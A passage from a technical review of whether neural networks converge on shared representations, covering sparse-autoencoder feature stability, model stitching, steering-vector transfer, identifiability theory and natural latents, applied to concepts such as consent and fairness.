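They then matched the features one to one, choosing the matching with the highest average cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two directions). They did this separately for the encoder and the decoder. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. For a small Pythia model and SAEs with about 33,000 features, 42% were shared. For Llama 3 8B and SAEs with about 131,000 features, 30% were shared.

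The cosine threshold of 0.7 is fairly generous. It allows an angle of about 46 degrees between two "shared" features, so they can still rank many inputs differently. Training more SAEs kept producing new features. With nine SAEs of the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest partner in another SAE responded to fragments of longer words. Any single SAE therefore misses features that another would find. Larger SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their features, but longer training raised the fraction.

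Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked whether each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. They compared only the decoder directions, again requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for a match. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in no more than 5%.

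Removing unstable features hurt the reconstruction far less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Descriptions of stable features more often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles or broad groups of meanings, so a concept such as consent is more likely to be among the stable features.

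Some of the instability may arise because SAEs divide the same space in different ways. For example, a network might represent consent to treatment and consent to data sharing as two directions in a plane. One SAE might find those two directions, while another might find one direction for consent in general and one for the contrast between treatment and data sharing. Both pairs describe the same plane, even if no direction in one pair is close to a direction in the other.

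Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this. The directions of unstable features in one SAE spanned a space that also accounted well for the unstable features of other SAEs. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The spaces in GPT-2 were much less compact than a plane. Their effective number of dimensions was about 60% of that of the full activation space, so knowing the space locates a concept only loosely.

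More training made features more stable, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. An older SAE design was much more stable, with 76 to 81% of its features stable, but its reconstructions were less accurate. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the resulting features were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could still score well, so a high-scoring description is weak evidence that a feature is real.

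In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead. They compared SAEs of Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens were already close to the reference in reconstruction, but did not yet match its features closely. The table shows how many features had the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings, and how many of those also passed the cosine threshold of 0.7. ReLU is the older SAE design, and BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features.

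| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: also above 0.7 | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Even these figures may be too high for independent runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same index number in both SAEs, including one pair whose directions are barely aligned. With thousands of features, that would be unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights. If they did, some of the matches probably come from those shared starting weights.

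An SAE feature for consent may be only one of several reasonable ways to divide up what the network represents, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the definitive concept. An SAE with another starting point might divide things differently. A developer who wants to monitor consent could train several SAEs and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from such features without an apparent loss of accuracy. All these comparisons used the same language model, so the instability is weak evidence about the anchoring claim. It shows that SAEs are an unreliable way to find a shared concept, which could still exist.

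### Joining two networks

A more direct test is whether one network can use another's representations. Model stitching connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, with a small trainable layer between them. If the combined network performs well, the later layers can use what the early layers produce, but the two networks may not represent the same things.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) warn in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that stitched models can work together without sharing structure. Suppose one network represents whether a form has a signature, and another represents whether a patient understood and agreed. If every signed form in the training data comes from a patient who agreed, the connecting layer can learn to turn "signed" into "agreed". The combined network will then make no mistakes on that data, but it will misclassify patients who signed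 without understanding.

The training method for the connecting layer affects how easily this happens. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) calls two common methods potentially "overly forgiving". One trains the combined network to give the correct labels, and the other trains it to give the same outputs as the second network. In both, the connecting layer can exploit irregularities in how the networks make decisions. Matching the activations directly at the join can be too strict, because it doesn't account for which differences affect the later layers. The paper instead proposes training the combined network to match the second network's internal activations from the join almost to the output.

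To check how much the connecting layer has learned on its own, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests replacing the first network with one that has random weights as a control. If the combination still performs well, most of the performance comes from the connecting layer or the later layers, so it isn't evidence of shared representations.

### Directions that change a model's output

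A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a network's activations to make a concept more or less present in its output. If one network's steering vector works in another, the networks share more than matching activity, because the vector must also affect the later layers similarly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) cites several groups that have transferred steering vectors between models. Among them, Lee, Weber and colleagues used linear maps fitted by least squares in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025).

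A general linear map can rotate, stretch and shear, which may hide real differences between the models. Murphy and Brostow tested how much of the transfer a rotation alone can achieve. They fitted the rotation on one set of words and tested it on others, so it could not succeed by memorising individual words.

They obtained the vectors with the Jacobian lens, a method other researchers had introduced earlier in 2026 to study Claude models.

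1. Choose a layer. For many passages of text, calculate how a small change in that layer's activations would change the final layer's activations at the same position and later ones. The table of these rates of change is a Jacobian, and averaging over positions and passages gives a matrix *J*.
2. Take the output vector *u*ₜ of a word *t*. The model scores the word by the inner product of *u*ₜ with the final activations, apart from a rescaling.
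3. Compute *v*ₜ = *J*ᵀ*u*ₜ.

If someone adds a small vector δ to the chosen layer, the score of word *t* changes on average in proportion to the inner product of *v*ₜ and δ. The vector *v*ₜ is therefore the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce the word, immediately or later in the text. Murphy and Brostow call the collection of these vectors the model's J-space. Unlike ordinary activations, the vectors contain information about the read-out, because they depend on what the later layers do with a change. They are averages that hold only for small changes, but when Murphy and Brostow added a word's vector at mid-depth, the word became the top candidate for 92 to 100% of the tested words in 18 of 19 models.

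#### Do language models have similar J-spaces?

Murphy and Brostow compared 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. They computed each model's vectors for 1,456 words and measured how similar the words' vectors were to each other. They then compared these similarities between models, using a version of CKA that corrects for chance similarity. Between models of different families, the score rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. When they shuffled the words, the score was 0.002.

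Much of this agreement comes from the output vectors, which scored 0.64 without any intermediate layers. When the researchers reset the intermediate layers of ten models to random weights, the score was 0.57. The trained layers therefore added 0.14 to 0.21, depending on the baseline. Shared word statistics explain only a little of the total, since the score was still 0.72 after the researchers removed the part predictable from which words occur together.

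Size made less difference. CKA increased by about 0.05 for every tenfold increase in parameters, but most of the growth occurred below about one billion parameters, and CKA levelled off in larger models. The mKNN score also rose with size within every family. As in the earlier studies, whether similarity appears to keep growing depends partly on the measure.

#### Can a rotation carry a word to another model?

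For each pair of models, Murphy and Brostow looked for the rotation *R* that brought one model's vectors *a*ₜ as close as possible to the other's vectors *b*ₜ:

*R* = the rotation that minimises Σₜ ‖*R**a*ₜ − *b*ₜ‖²

The solution may also include reflections. It was fitted on 6,000 words, then used to transfer the vectors of 300 words that shared no stem with the first set.

A successfully transferred vector for "dog" should make "dog" more likely and also raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow measured the transferred vector's effects on 2,499 other words and compared them with those of the receiving model's own vector for the same word. With the rotation, the correlation was 0.78 in middle layers and 0.72 in late ones, or 92% of the 0.85 and 0.78 reached by the best unrestricted linear map. A rotation fitted on wrongly paired words did not work.

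A rotation of ordinary activations transferred slightly better, with a correlation of 0.81, so the evidence for a shared arrangement does not depend on the Jacobian lens. With either method, researchers have to fit a new rotation for each pair of models. A harm classifier copied from one model to another without that rotation would measure the wrong direction, as in the example at the start of this section.

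A word can have different associations in two models even when transfer between them succeeds. When the researchers steered models from different families, each with its own vector for the same word, the side effects correlated at only 0.44 to 0.51. Steering towards "consent" might mainly raise "permission" in one model and "signature" in another. The correlation for ordinary activations was higher, at 0.62 to 0.68.

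#### What happens between language and vision?

Murphy and Brostow also transferred vectors from language models to Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images; SDXL, which generates images from text; and 19 image classifiers trained without text. The last two rows of the table give the rise in the target's score relative to the alternatives, in natural-logarithm units, where a rise of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

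| Transfer | Measure | Rotated vector | Best linear map | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model to Qwen3-VL | Names the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| Language model to SDXL | Draws the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| Language model to image classifier | Rise in score | 3.1 | 3.7 | 13.5 |
| Image classifier to language model | Rise in score | 3.1 | 3.7 | 15.7 |

Murphy and Brostow showed Qwen3-VL two photographs of a dog side by side and added the rotated difference between "elephant" and "dog" to one half of the image. The model then reported an elephant in that half only. This worked in 92% of such tests with different objects. But Qwen3-VL and SDXL both learned from images paired with text, so training may have taught them to connect images with text.

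In the image classifiers, which are a better test of convergence without shared data, the rotated vectors had only 20 to 23% of the effect of the receiver's own vectors. The transfer is real, since a rise of 3.1 multiplies the odds by about 22, but it is coarse. About two-thirds of the effect also went to related classes, and the intended class beat all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. This resembles the broad agreement between vision and language that other researchers found by comparing activations.

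These classifiers also drew on human concepts, because people chose their 1,000 categories from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. When Murphy and Brostow trained simple classifiers on top of vision models that had learned without labels, J-space agreement with language models was lower than for the same networks with random layers, although the vision models' ordinary activations did agree with those of language models. So the J-space result may depend on training a network end to end to predict human-defined categories.

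#### Character traits

All the transfers to image models involved visible objects. The language-model comparisons included verbs, adjectives and adverbs, but Murphy and Brostow do not report separate results for abstract words. The closest they come to values is a small experiment with character traits in four chat models. They obtained a vector for each of seven traits by averaging the activations over a model's replies and taking differences. They then transferred the vectors using a rotation fitted to ordinary activations on 6,000 single words, excluding the trait words and related words.

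Across 12 transfers between model families, every testable trait moved in the expected direction, and the transferred vectors had on average 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector. The rotation was fitted without trait words, so this is good evidence that the shared arrangement extends beyond the meanings of single words. It is weaker evidence that the traits are the same in both models. A vector for frankness could make two models more direct but also make one of them careless with private information, and a test that measured only directness would count the transfer as a success.

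## Why would networks converge, and what does the theory guarantee?

Measurements show how similar current networks are, but whether future networks will also be similar depends on why networks converge. Researchers have offered informal explanations for convergence in real networks, but their theorems hold only for idealised learners.

### Three pressures

Huh and colleagues suggest that three pressures in training push networks towards the same representation.

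One reason networks might converge is the number of tasks they have to do. A network that only has to separate signed consent forms from unsigned ones can succeed in many ways, for example by looking for ink in the bottom corner. If it must also summarise what the doctor explained and predict which patients will object later, most of those ways stop working. Each added task can only shrink the set of representations that work for all of them. Predicting the next word across much of the internet amounts to a huge number of tasks, so few representations should suit it. The argument assumes that those few resemble one another, which doesn't follow from there being few. It also leaves out systems built for one purpose, which Huh and colleagues accept may do best with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

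Capacity is another pressure toward convergence. A larger network can compute more functions, so it is more likely to be able to compute the best possible representation. Two large networks may therefore both learn that representation, even if two smaller ones would learn different approximations of it. This argument assumes that a single best representation exists, that training finds it, and that different training objectives have much the same optimum.

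Greater capacity also works against convergence, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. Huh and colleagues expect a bias towards simplicity to counteract this. Networks tend to find simple fits even when nothing in training explicitly rewards simplicity, and this bias may be stronger in larger networks. It can produce convergence only if the same solutions are simple for networks of different designs.

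These pressures act on concepts only indirectly. They push a network to distinguish informed agreement from just ticking a box only if the difference matters somewhere in its training.

### What would a perfect learner converge on?

Huh and colleagues also worked out an idealised case in which convergence is exact. In this case, the world is a sequence of discrete events, and a camera or a writer turns each event into an observation. The learner is contrastive, meaning it learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random.

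By Bayes' rule, the odds that observations *a* and *b* occurred together are

P(together | *a*, *b*) / P(random | *a*, *b*) = [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))] × constant

where P(*a*, *b*) is the probability of finding both in the same window of time, and the constant depends only on how many pairs of each sort the learner sees. The logarithm of the bracketed ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of *a* and *b*:

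PMI(*a*, *b*) = ln [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))]

It is zero if the two occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. The learner uses the inner product of its two vectors as its estimate of the log odds. A perfect learner therefore satisfies

⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = PMI(*a*, *b*) + constant

Inner products cannot reproduce every table of numbers, so Huh and colleagues assume the world is smooth enough for inner products to reproduce the table used in their argument.

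The last step adds a second kind of observation. Suppose every event has exactly one photograph and one description, and each is unique to that event. Photographs and descriptions are then two sets of labels for the same events, and relabelling events does not change how often they occur together. A perfect learner trained on photographs will therefore have the same table of similarities as one trained on descriptions, apart from the constant.

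Huh and colleagues tested this with colours. They built one representation from how often colours occur near each other in photographs and took others from language models. All roughly reproduced the arrangement of colours in human perception. Colours are a favourable case, since they are visible and have common names.

#### Two perfect learners can disagree about fairness

The result depends on both learners observing events with the same probabilities. Suppose "fair" and "equal split" each appear in a tenth of the passages in each of two collections of text. In collection A, the writers mostly think that equal shares are fair. In collection B, many think that people should be paid according to what they contribute, and the two expressions appear together only as often as they would by chance.

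| | Collection A | Collection B | Equal mix of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P("fair") | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| P("equal split") | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| P(both) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| PMI | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | ln 1 = 0 | ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92 |

A perfect learner trained on A places "fair" close to "equal split", and a perfect learner trained on B does not. Neither has made a mistake, and more text from the same writers would not make them agree. Training both on the mixture would make them agree, but on a value that matches neither group's usage. Huh and colleagues similarly expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately and exaggerate them less.

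Today's leading language models learn from overlapping parts of the internet, so they are closer to the mixture than to separate collections.

#### "I believe in the freedom of speech"

The derivation also fails if observations do not correspond one to one with events. The sentence about free speech has this problem, because a photograph of a person at a microphone fits it and thousands of other sentences. No vision model, however large, can learn a distinction that its images do not contain.

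Huh and colleagues suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis for such cases, in which two networks converge only up to a limit set by their capacity and by how much information their inputs share. For concepts like consent or fairness, the limit between images and text is probably low. This limit is not a problem between two language models that read the same text, which fits the much closer agreement researchers have measured between such models.

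### What do equally good predictions leave open?

Most language models learn to predict the next token, unlike these contrastive learners, so the relevant theory is about how far a model's predictions determine its representation. Statisticians call this identifiability.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that calculate the probability of a token *y* after a text *x* as

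P(*y* | *x*) = exp(⟨*f*(*x*), *g*(*y*)⟩) / Σ exp(⟨*f*(*x*), *g*(*y*′)⟩)

Here *f*(*x*) is the network's final representation of the text *x*, *g*(*y*) is the output vector of the token *y*, and the sum runs over all tokens *y*′. Multiplying every *f*(*x*) by an invertible matrix *A*, and every *g*(*y*) by the transposed inverse of *A*, leaves all the inner products, and so all the predictions, unchanged. Predictions can therefore determine a representation at best up to an invertible linear transformation.

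Earlier work had proved that if two models make identical predictions and their vectors have the same number of dimensions, their final representations can differ only by an invertible linear map. The proof requires one model's vectors to spread across all the available dimensions, which is easy for a language model because it has far more tokens than dimensions. The guarantee does not extend to the middle layers, where researchers often look for concepts.

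A linear map can stretch as well as rotate, and stretching can change which items are neighbours. Suppose a network places informed agreement at (0, 0), a ticked box at (1, 0) and a spoken "yes" at (0, 2), so the ticked box is the nearest neighbour of informed agreement. If we multiply the first number of every representation by 3 and divide the first number of every output vector by 3, the network makes exactly the same predictions. But the ticked box moves to (3, 0), so the nearest neighbour is now the spoken "yes". Two models with identical behaviour can therefore have a low mKNN score.

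If two models' representations match perfectly, any concept that a linear classifier can detect in one can also be detected in the other by a linear classifier with different weights. For example, if a weighted sum of the numbers in one model's representation gives a harm score, a different weighted sum gives exactly the same score in the other model.

Other training objectives have similar guarantees. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports that supervised classifiers recover the hidden variables behind their data at best up to a linear mixture. Contrastive learning can recover them more precisely, up to a rotation or reflection, according to a proof by Zimmermann and colleagues described in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026). The proof assumes that the hidden variables lie on a sphere, that paired views vary around each other in a particular way, and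 that training uses infinitely many random pairs.

These proofs establish more than agreement. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes representations that are consistent across training runs from representations that are also correct, meaning that they recover what generated the data. Guaranteeing correctness requires extra assumptions about the world. The linear guarantee for language models covers only consistency, so two models could satisfy it while sharing the same mistaken concept of harm.

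#### Why does a rotation work so well in practice?

Murphy and Brostow could transfer steering vectors between language models almost as well with a rotation as with a general linear map, which is surprising if next-token prediction allows models' representations to differ by any invertible linear map. They attribute this partly to normalisation, in which a network rescales its activations to a standard length before using them. If the activations were stretched along one axis before this step, the next layer could not undo the effect, but it could undo a rotation. Normalisation therefore fixes the angles between each model's vectors.

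It does not make two models choose the same angles. Murphy and Brostow also found that replacing the usual normalisation in a vision model did not reduce the share of the best linear map's effect that a rotation achieves. They conjecture that the Platonic hypothesis explains the rest, with models recovering the same relations among concepts because they learn about the same world. If so, the rotation's success is evidence of convergence that current theory does not predict.

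#### Nearly equal predictions

Two separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen and colleagues proved that even when two models' predictions are nearly equal, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, their representations may not be nearly equivalent. KL divergence is the average loss in accuracy, in logarithmic units, from using one model's probabilities to predict outcomes drawn from the other's.

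The construction is easiest to picture with labels arranged around a circle. Each label has an output vector in its own direction, and the inputs with that label cluster nearby. A second model has the same clusters in a different order around the circle. As the output vectors in both models get longer, each model becomes almost certain of the right label for every input. The models then differ only in how they divide the tiny remaining probability among the wrong labels, so the KL divergence between them approaches zero. But the clusters are still in different orders, and no linear map can turn one order into the other.

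In a numerical version, lengthening the output vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates the two representations perfectly, never rose above 0.001.

Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar rearrangement in real image classifiers with two-dimensional representations. One classifier placed trucks between cars and ships, and another placed them between cars and horses. Their test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This is a weaker case than the theorem because the classifiers' predictions were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also makes it hard to avoid placing some unrelated classes side by side. In a separate experiment with artificial data, wider networks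 learned more similar predictions and representations, which supports the capacity argument on a small scale.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, a follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), does give a guarantee, based on the models' logits. These are the scores that a model converts into probabilities, in this case the inner products in the formula above. If two models have nearly equal logits for all tokens, including very unlikely ones, then one model's representations must be close to a linear transformation of the other's.

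A small KL divergence implies nearly equal logits only if no probability is too small. If every token has a probability of at least *τ*, then

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (ln *τ*)² / *τ*) × KL divergence

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, *τ* can be at most 1/50,000, which makes the multiplier at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 would then allow a squared logit distance of 23,000 or more, so the guarantee is useless in practice. For example, after "The patient signed the", nearly all the probability goes to a few words such as "form". Two models can agree on those words and still give very different logits to the thousands of unlikely ones.

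This matters for distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to imitate a larger teacher, usually by minimising KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues tested this method on an image dataset with labelled attributes and found that linear classifiers could separate the attributes in the teacher's representations but not in the student's. A student trained to match the teacher's logits preserved this structure better. A developer who distilled a safe model could therefore get a student that behaves almost identically in tests but has lost the direction for harm that the developer was monitoring.

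### Can the choice of training pairs guarantee convergence?

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) offers a stronger guarantee for another kind of network, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA learns to give similar vectors to two views of the same thing. A second part of its objective stops it from giving every input the same vector.

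The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states and that each kind of data, such as images or text, uniquely identifies every state. The networks must be perfectly trained, and their training pairs must connect the same states with the same frequencies. If the training problem also has only one solution up to rotation, all the networks learn the same representation up to rotation. The proof is short because, under these assumptions, training on images and training on text are the same mathematical problem with different labels for the states.

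The training pairs determine whether there is only one solution. The states can be treated as points in a graph, where the link between two states is stronger the more often training pairs them. A network with *k* dimensions learns the *k* strongest patterns in this graph. If pattern *k* is stronger than pattern *k* + 1 by an amount *δ*, the solution is unique up to rotation. If they are equally strong, one network may learn pattern *k* and another may learn pattern *k* + 1.

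When images and text connect the states somewhat differently, the two representations can differ by at most

(2√2 / *δ*) × ‖*K*₁ − *K*₂‖

where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the tables of link strengths and the double bars measure the overall size of their difference. Strong, well-separated patterns are therefore well protected, and those near the cut-off may not match at all. A concept that accounts for little of the variation in the data, as a fine distinction about consent might, has the least protection.

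#### Good views and bad views

Balestriero and LeCun call two descriptions of one scene good views, and two damaged copies of one description bad views. The damaged copies share their author's wording, so the network may use some of its dimensions to represent wording, which has no counterpart in an image. Balestriero and LeCun say next-token prediction has the same weakness, because the beginning and the continuation of a text share an author. They present this claim as a prediction to test, since their theorem does not strictly cover language models.

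They tested it by training one text network in three ways on captions of Flickr photographs, then comparing each version with a separately trained image network. With *k* = 10, the mKNN score was 0.062 for good views, 0.047 for bad views and 0.042 for next-token prediction. Chance would give 0.010. Giving the next-token version two captions of the same photograph at once raised its score only to 0.043, so the advantage came from how the network used the pairs, not just from having them.

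On the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs that Huh and colleagues used, a 109-million-parameter good-view network scored 0.184 for alignment with DINOv2, while Qwen2.5, a 72-billion-parameter language model, scored 0.154. This comparison favours the smaller network because its training texts all described images, and an image captioner wrote many of them. The benchmark also mostly measures broad categories. Still, good views clearly did better in the controlled comparisons, so the training objective matters as well as size.

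#### Does the theorem apply to its own example?

Within weeks, *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) pointed out that training never connects one state with another if the two views show the same state and each view identifies it completely. The network only has to give each state a consistent vector, and almost any assignment of vectors will work.

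Li's smallest case has three states and a one-dimensional representation. The invented example below gives each state the same probability.

| State | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 1.22 | 0.71 |
| Fraud | −1.22 | 0.71 |
| Gift | 0 | −1.41 |

Both networks solve the training problem perfectly. In each, the numbers average zero and have a variance of 1, as the objective requires. But network A places theft and fraud as far apart as possible, while network B gives them the same value, so no rotation or reflection can turn one into the other.

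The theorem is still valid, because it assumes a unique solution and allows training pairs to connect different states. Li shows that the solution is not unique under the most natural reading of "two observations of one scene", unless the network has enough dimensions to represent every difference between states. The experiments also fall outside the theorem because a caption does not identify everything in a photograph, as Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge. This may help in practice, since one caption can fit many scenes and so connect them. The experiments are still good evidence that paired descriptions increase agreement, but the theorem does not explain why.

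With value-laden concepts, it is also hard to decide what counts as two views of the same thing. Suppose an employer calls a dismissal "necessary" and a trade union calls it "unfair". A network trained to give both descriptions the same vector would learn that someone lost a job, but training would encourage it to discard the evaluation as a matter of wording. If developers instead paired only descriptions that agreed on the evaluation, the network could learn a concept of fairness, but the developers would have selected that concept.

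### When can one mind's concepts be translated into another's?

The results so far concern particular kinds of network. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider the more general case of two agents that make the same predictions using different internal concepts. They ask when one agent can be sure that its concept has a counterpart in the other's model.

Their answer depends on natural latents. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two observable parts of the world, and let Λ be a latent, or hidden, variable. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

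1. **Mediation.** Λ explains all the dependence between the two parts. Once an agent knows Λ, learning about *X*₁ provides no further information about *X*₂:

   P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ)

2. **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ. If *H* is the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits, then

   *H*(Λ | *X*₁) = 0 and *H*(Λ | *X*₂) = 0

For example, *X*₁ and *X*₂ could be the detailed states of two regions some distance apart in a container of gas that has settled to an even temperature. Measuring either region gives the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the motion of the molecules in one region provides almost no further information about the other.

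#### The translation theorem

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to every outcome of *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

In one direction, Bob's latent must contain the information in Alice's. Alice can work out her latent from *X*₁ alone or from *X*₂ alone, so the two parts share that information. Bob's latent satisfies mediation, so everything the two parts share must pass through it.

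For the other direction, suppose Bob uses *X*₁ itself as his latent. Mediation holds trivially, because once he knows *X*₁, it gives him no further information about *X*₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in this case, she must be able to work it out from *X*₁ alone. By the same argument, she must also be able to work it out from *X*₂ alone, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

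The theorem doesn't require Bob to have Alice's concept. If he remembers all of *X*₁, her concept is a function of what he knows, even if he has no such concept himself. In the same way, a hospital's archive contains enough information to work out which patients gave informed consent, but the archive has no concept of consent. Alice's and Bob's latents determine each other only if Bob's is natural too. Even then, the relation between them can be any one-to-one function. It need not be linear, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a classifier or steering vector could find the concept.

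#### A coin of unknown bias

Someone flips a coin 1,000 times, then flips it another 1,000 times. The coin's bias, which is its probability of landing heads, is fixed but unknown, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand.

The bias satisfies mediation exactly. If we know it is 0.7, the first batch of flips doesn't help us predict the second. The bias satisfies redundancy approximately, because one batch might suggest 0.70 and the other 0.71. Wentworth and Lorell use a die as a similar informal example of a natural latent, without calculating the error.

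They do calculate the error for a cruder concept. Suppose Alice considers only whether heads or tails came up more often, and Bob considers the coin's bias. Alice can usually work out the majority in the first batch from the second, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit if she had no flips to go on. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair, because their majority can easily differ between batches.

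Bob can translate the bias into Alice's majority, but Alice cannot recover the bias from "mostly heads", because biases of 0.6 and 0.9 both produce it.

#### Old theories and new ones

Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to scientific change, with Alice as the old theory and Bob as the new one. Suppose the old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and the new theory has its own latents to explain how they interact. Any natural latent of the old theory is then a function of the new theory's latents. This is one explanation of why general relativity has to agree with Newton's theory wherever Newton's predictions were right. Similarly, a later theory may describe a gas entirely in terms of molecules, but temperature can still be calculated from that description.

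This is the theoretical result closest to the anchoring claim. If informed consent were a natural latent, an AI that developed a far better model of medicine would still have the information needed to recover the old concept. The guarantee covers only the parts of the world where the old predictions were correct, and the AI could still stop using the concept.

#### What the theorem assumes

The agents must assign the same probabilities to the observations. The two learners in the fairness example do not, because one expects "equal split" near "fair" more often than the other. Wentworth and Lorell allow for small errors in mediation and redundancy, but their theorem requires these probabilities to match exactly. The probabilities two language models assign match only approximately.

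A natural latent may also not exist. In the exact case, it must be a quantity that can be calculated from either part of the world and that explains all the dependence between them. Many pairs of observations have no such quantity.

The theorem does not show that neural networks learn natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give intuitive reasons to expect that they do, but these reasons, like the three pressures, only make convergence plausible. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the dependence between two parts of the world, so a system with limited room for intermediate results should tend to use it. It is also the largest summary that either part provides alone, so it suits a system that must work with missing information.

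### Do harm and fairness meet the conditions?

Wentworth and Lorell's examples are systems such as gases and dice. Some harms seem similar. A broken leg shows in an X-ray and in the patient's walk, so either observation reveals it. If the latent includes how bad the break is, it also explains most of the connection between the two observations.

Other harms leave no such traces. If a hospital secretly sells a patient's records, the server log may show the sale, but the patient's health and behaviour do not. An observer who sees only the patient cannot tell that anything happened, so redundancy fails. "The records were sold" would be a natural latent over other observations, such as the log and the buyer's copy of the records. But whether the sale was harmful depends on what the patient had agreed to and on why privacy matters, so "the sale was harmful" qualifies much less easily.

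Fairness may qualify in a different way. Suppose 1,000 people from one town say whether a particular division of an inheritance is fair, and are then split at random into two groups of 500. Each group's answers show roughly what share of the town considers the division fair. If people answer independently, that share explains the whole connection between the two groups' answers, which makes it about as natural a latent as the coin's bias.

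But these agents would share only a concept of the town's opinion. In a second town with other customs, a different proportion of residents could call the same thing fair, and their answers would then poorly predict the first town's. An AI that modelled both towns well would need a separate latent for each, and the theorem would give it no way to tell which one its developers meant by "fair".

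## Do networks share representations of moral and other value-laden concepts?

The anchoring claim depends on networks converging on concepts such as harm and consent, but most measurements of convergence use photographs, captions or common words. A direct test would compare value-laden sentences, such as "The landlord kept the deposit out of spite", with concrete ones, such as "The landlord painted the kitchen green". Researchers would score how similarly pairs of networks represent each set, correct the scores with null calibration, and repeat the comparison for networks of several sizes. If value-laden concepts converge as well as concrete ones, the two scores should be about equal and rise together as networks get larger.

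A literature search in October 2026 found no study that does this, although one may exist.

Scoring the lists separately would matter. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) used a task in which people pick the odd one out of three items, and found that agreement between people and language models depends critically on concreteness, or how far a word refers to something physical. If agreement between two models also depends on concreteness, they could score well on a mixed list just because both keep "spite" apart from "kitchen". The words on each list would also have to be equally common, because models agree less on rarer words.

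People's definitions vary more for abstract words than for concrete ones, according to a study cited in *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026). The paper suggests that shared physical objects stabilise concepts such as "apple", while social and abstract concepts depend more on convention and on what each person has read and heard. The difference could be smaller for language models because they learn concrete concepts such as "kitchen" from text too, although the people who wrote that text had seen kitchens.

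### Adding a second language to a model's training

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) came closest to the direct test in *Double Trouble*. They trained 40 language models of the same design, each with 310 million parameters. Some learned only English, and others learned English plus one of eight other languages, including Chinese, Persian and German. The researchers then compared where the models placed English concepts.

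1. They found the rotation that best matched one model's vectors for 3,000 common English words to the other's.
2. In each model, they took the direction from one word to a contrasting word, such as from "duty" to "freedom" or from "honor" to "shame". They used 50 such contrasts.
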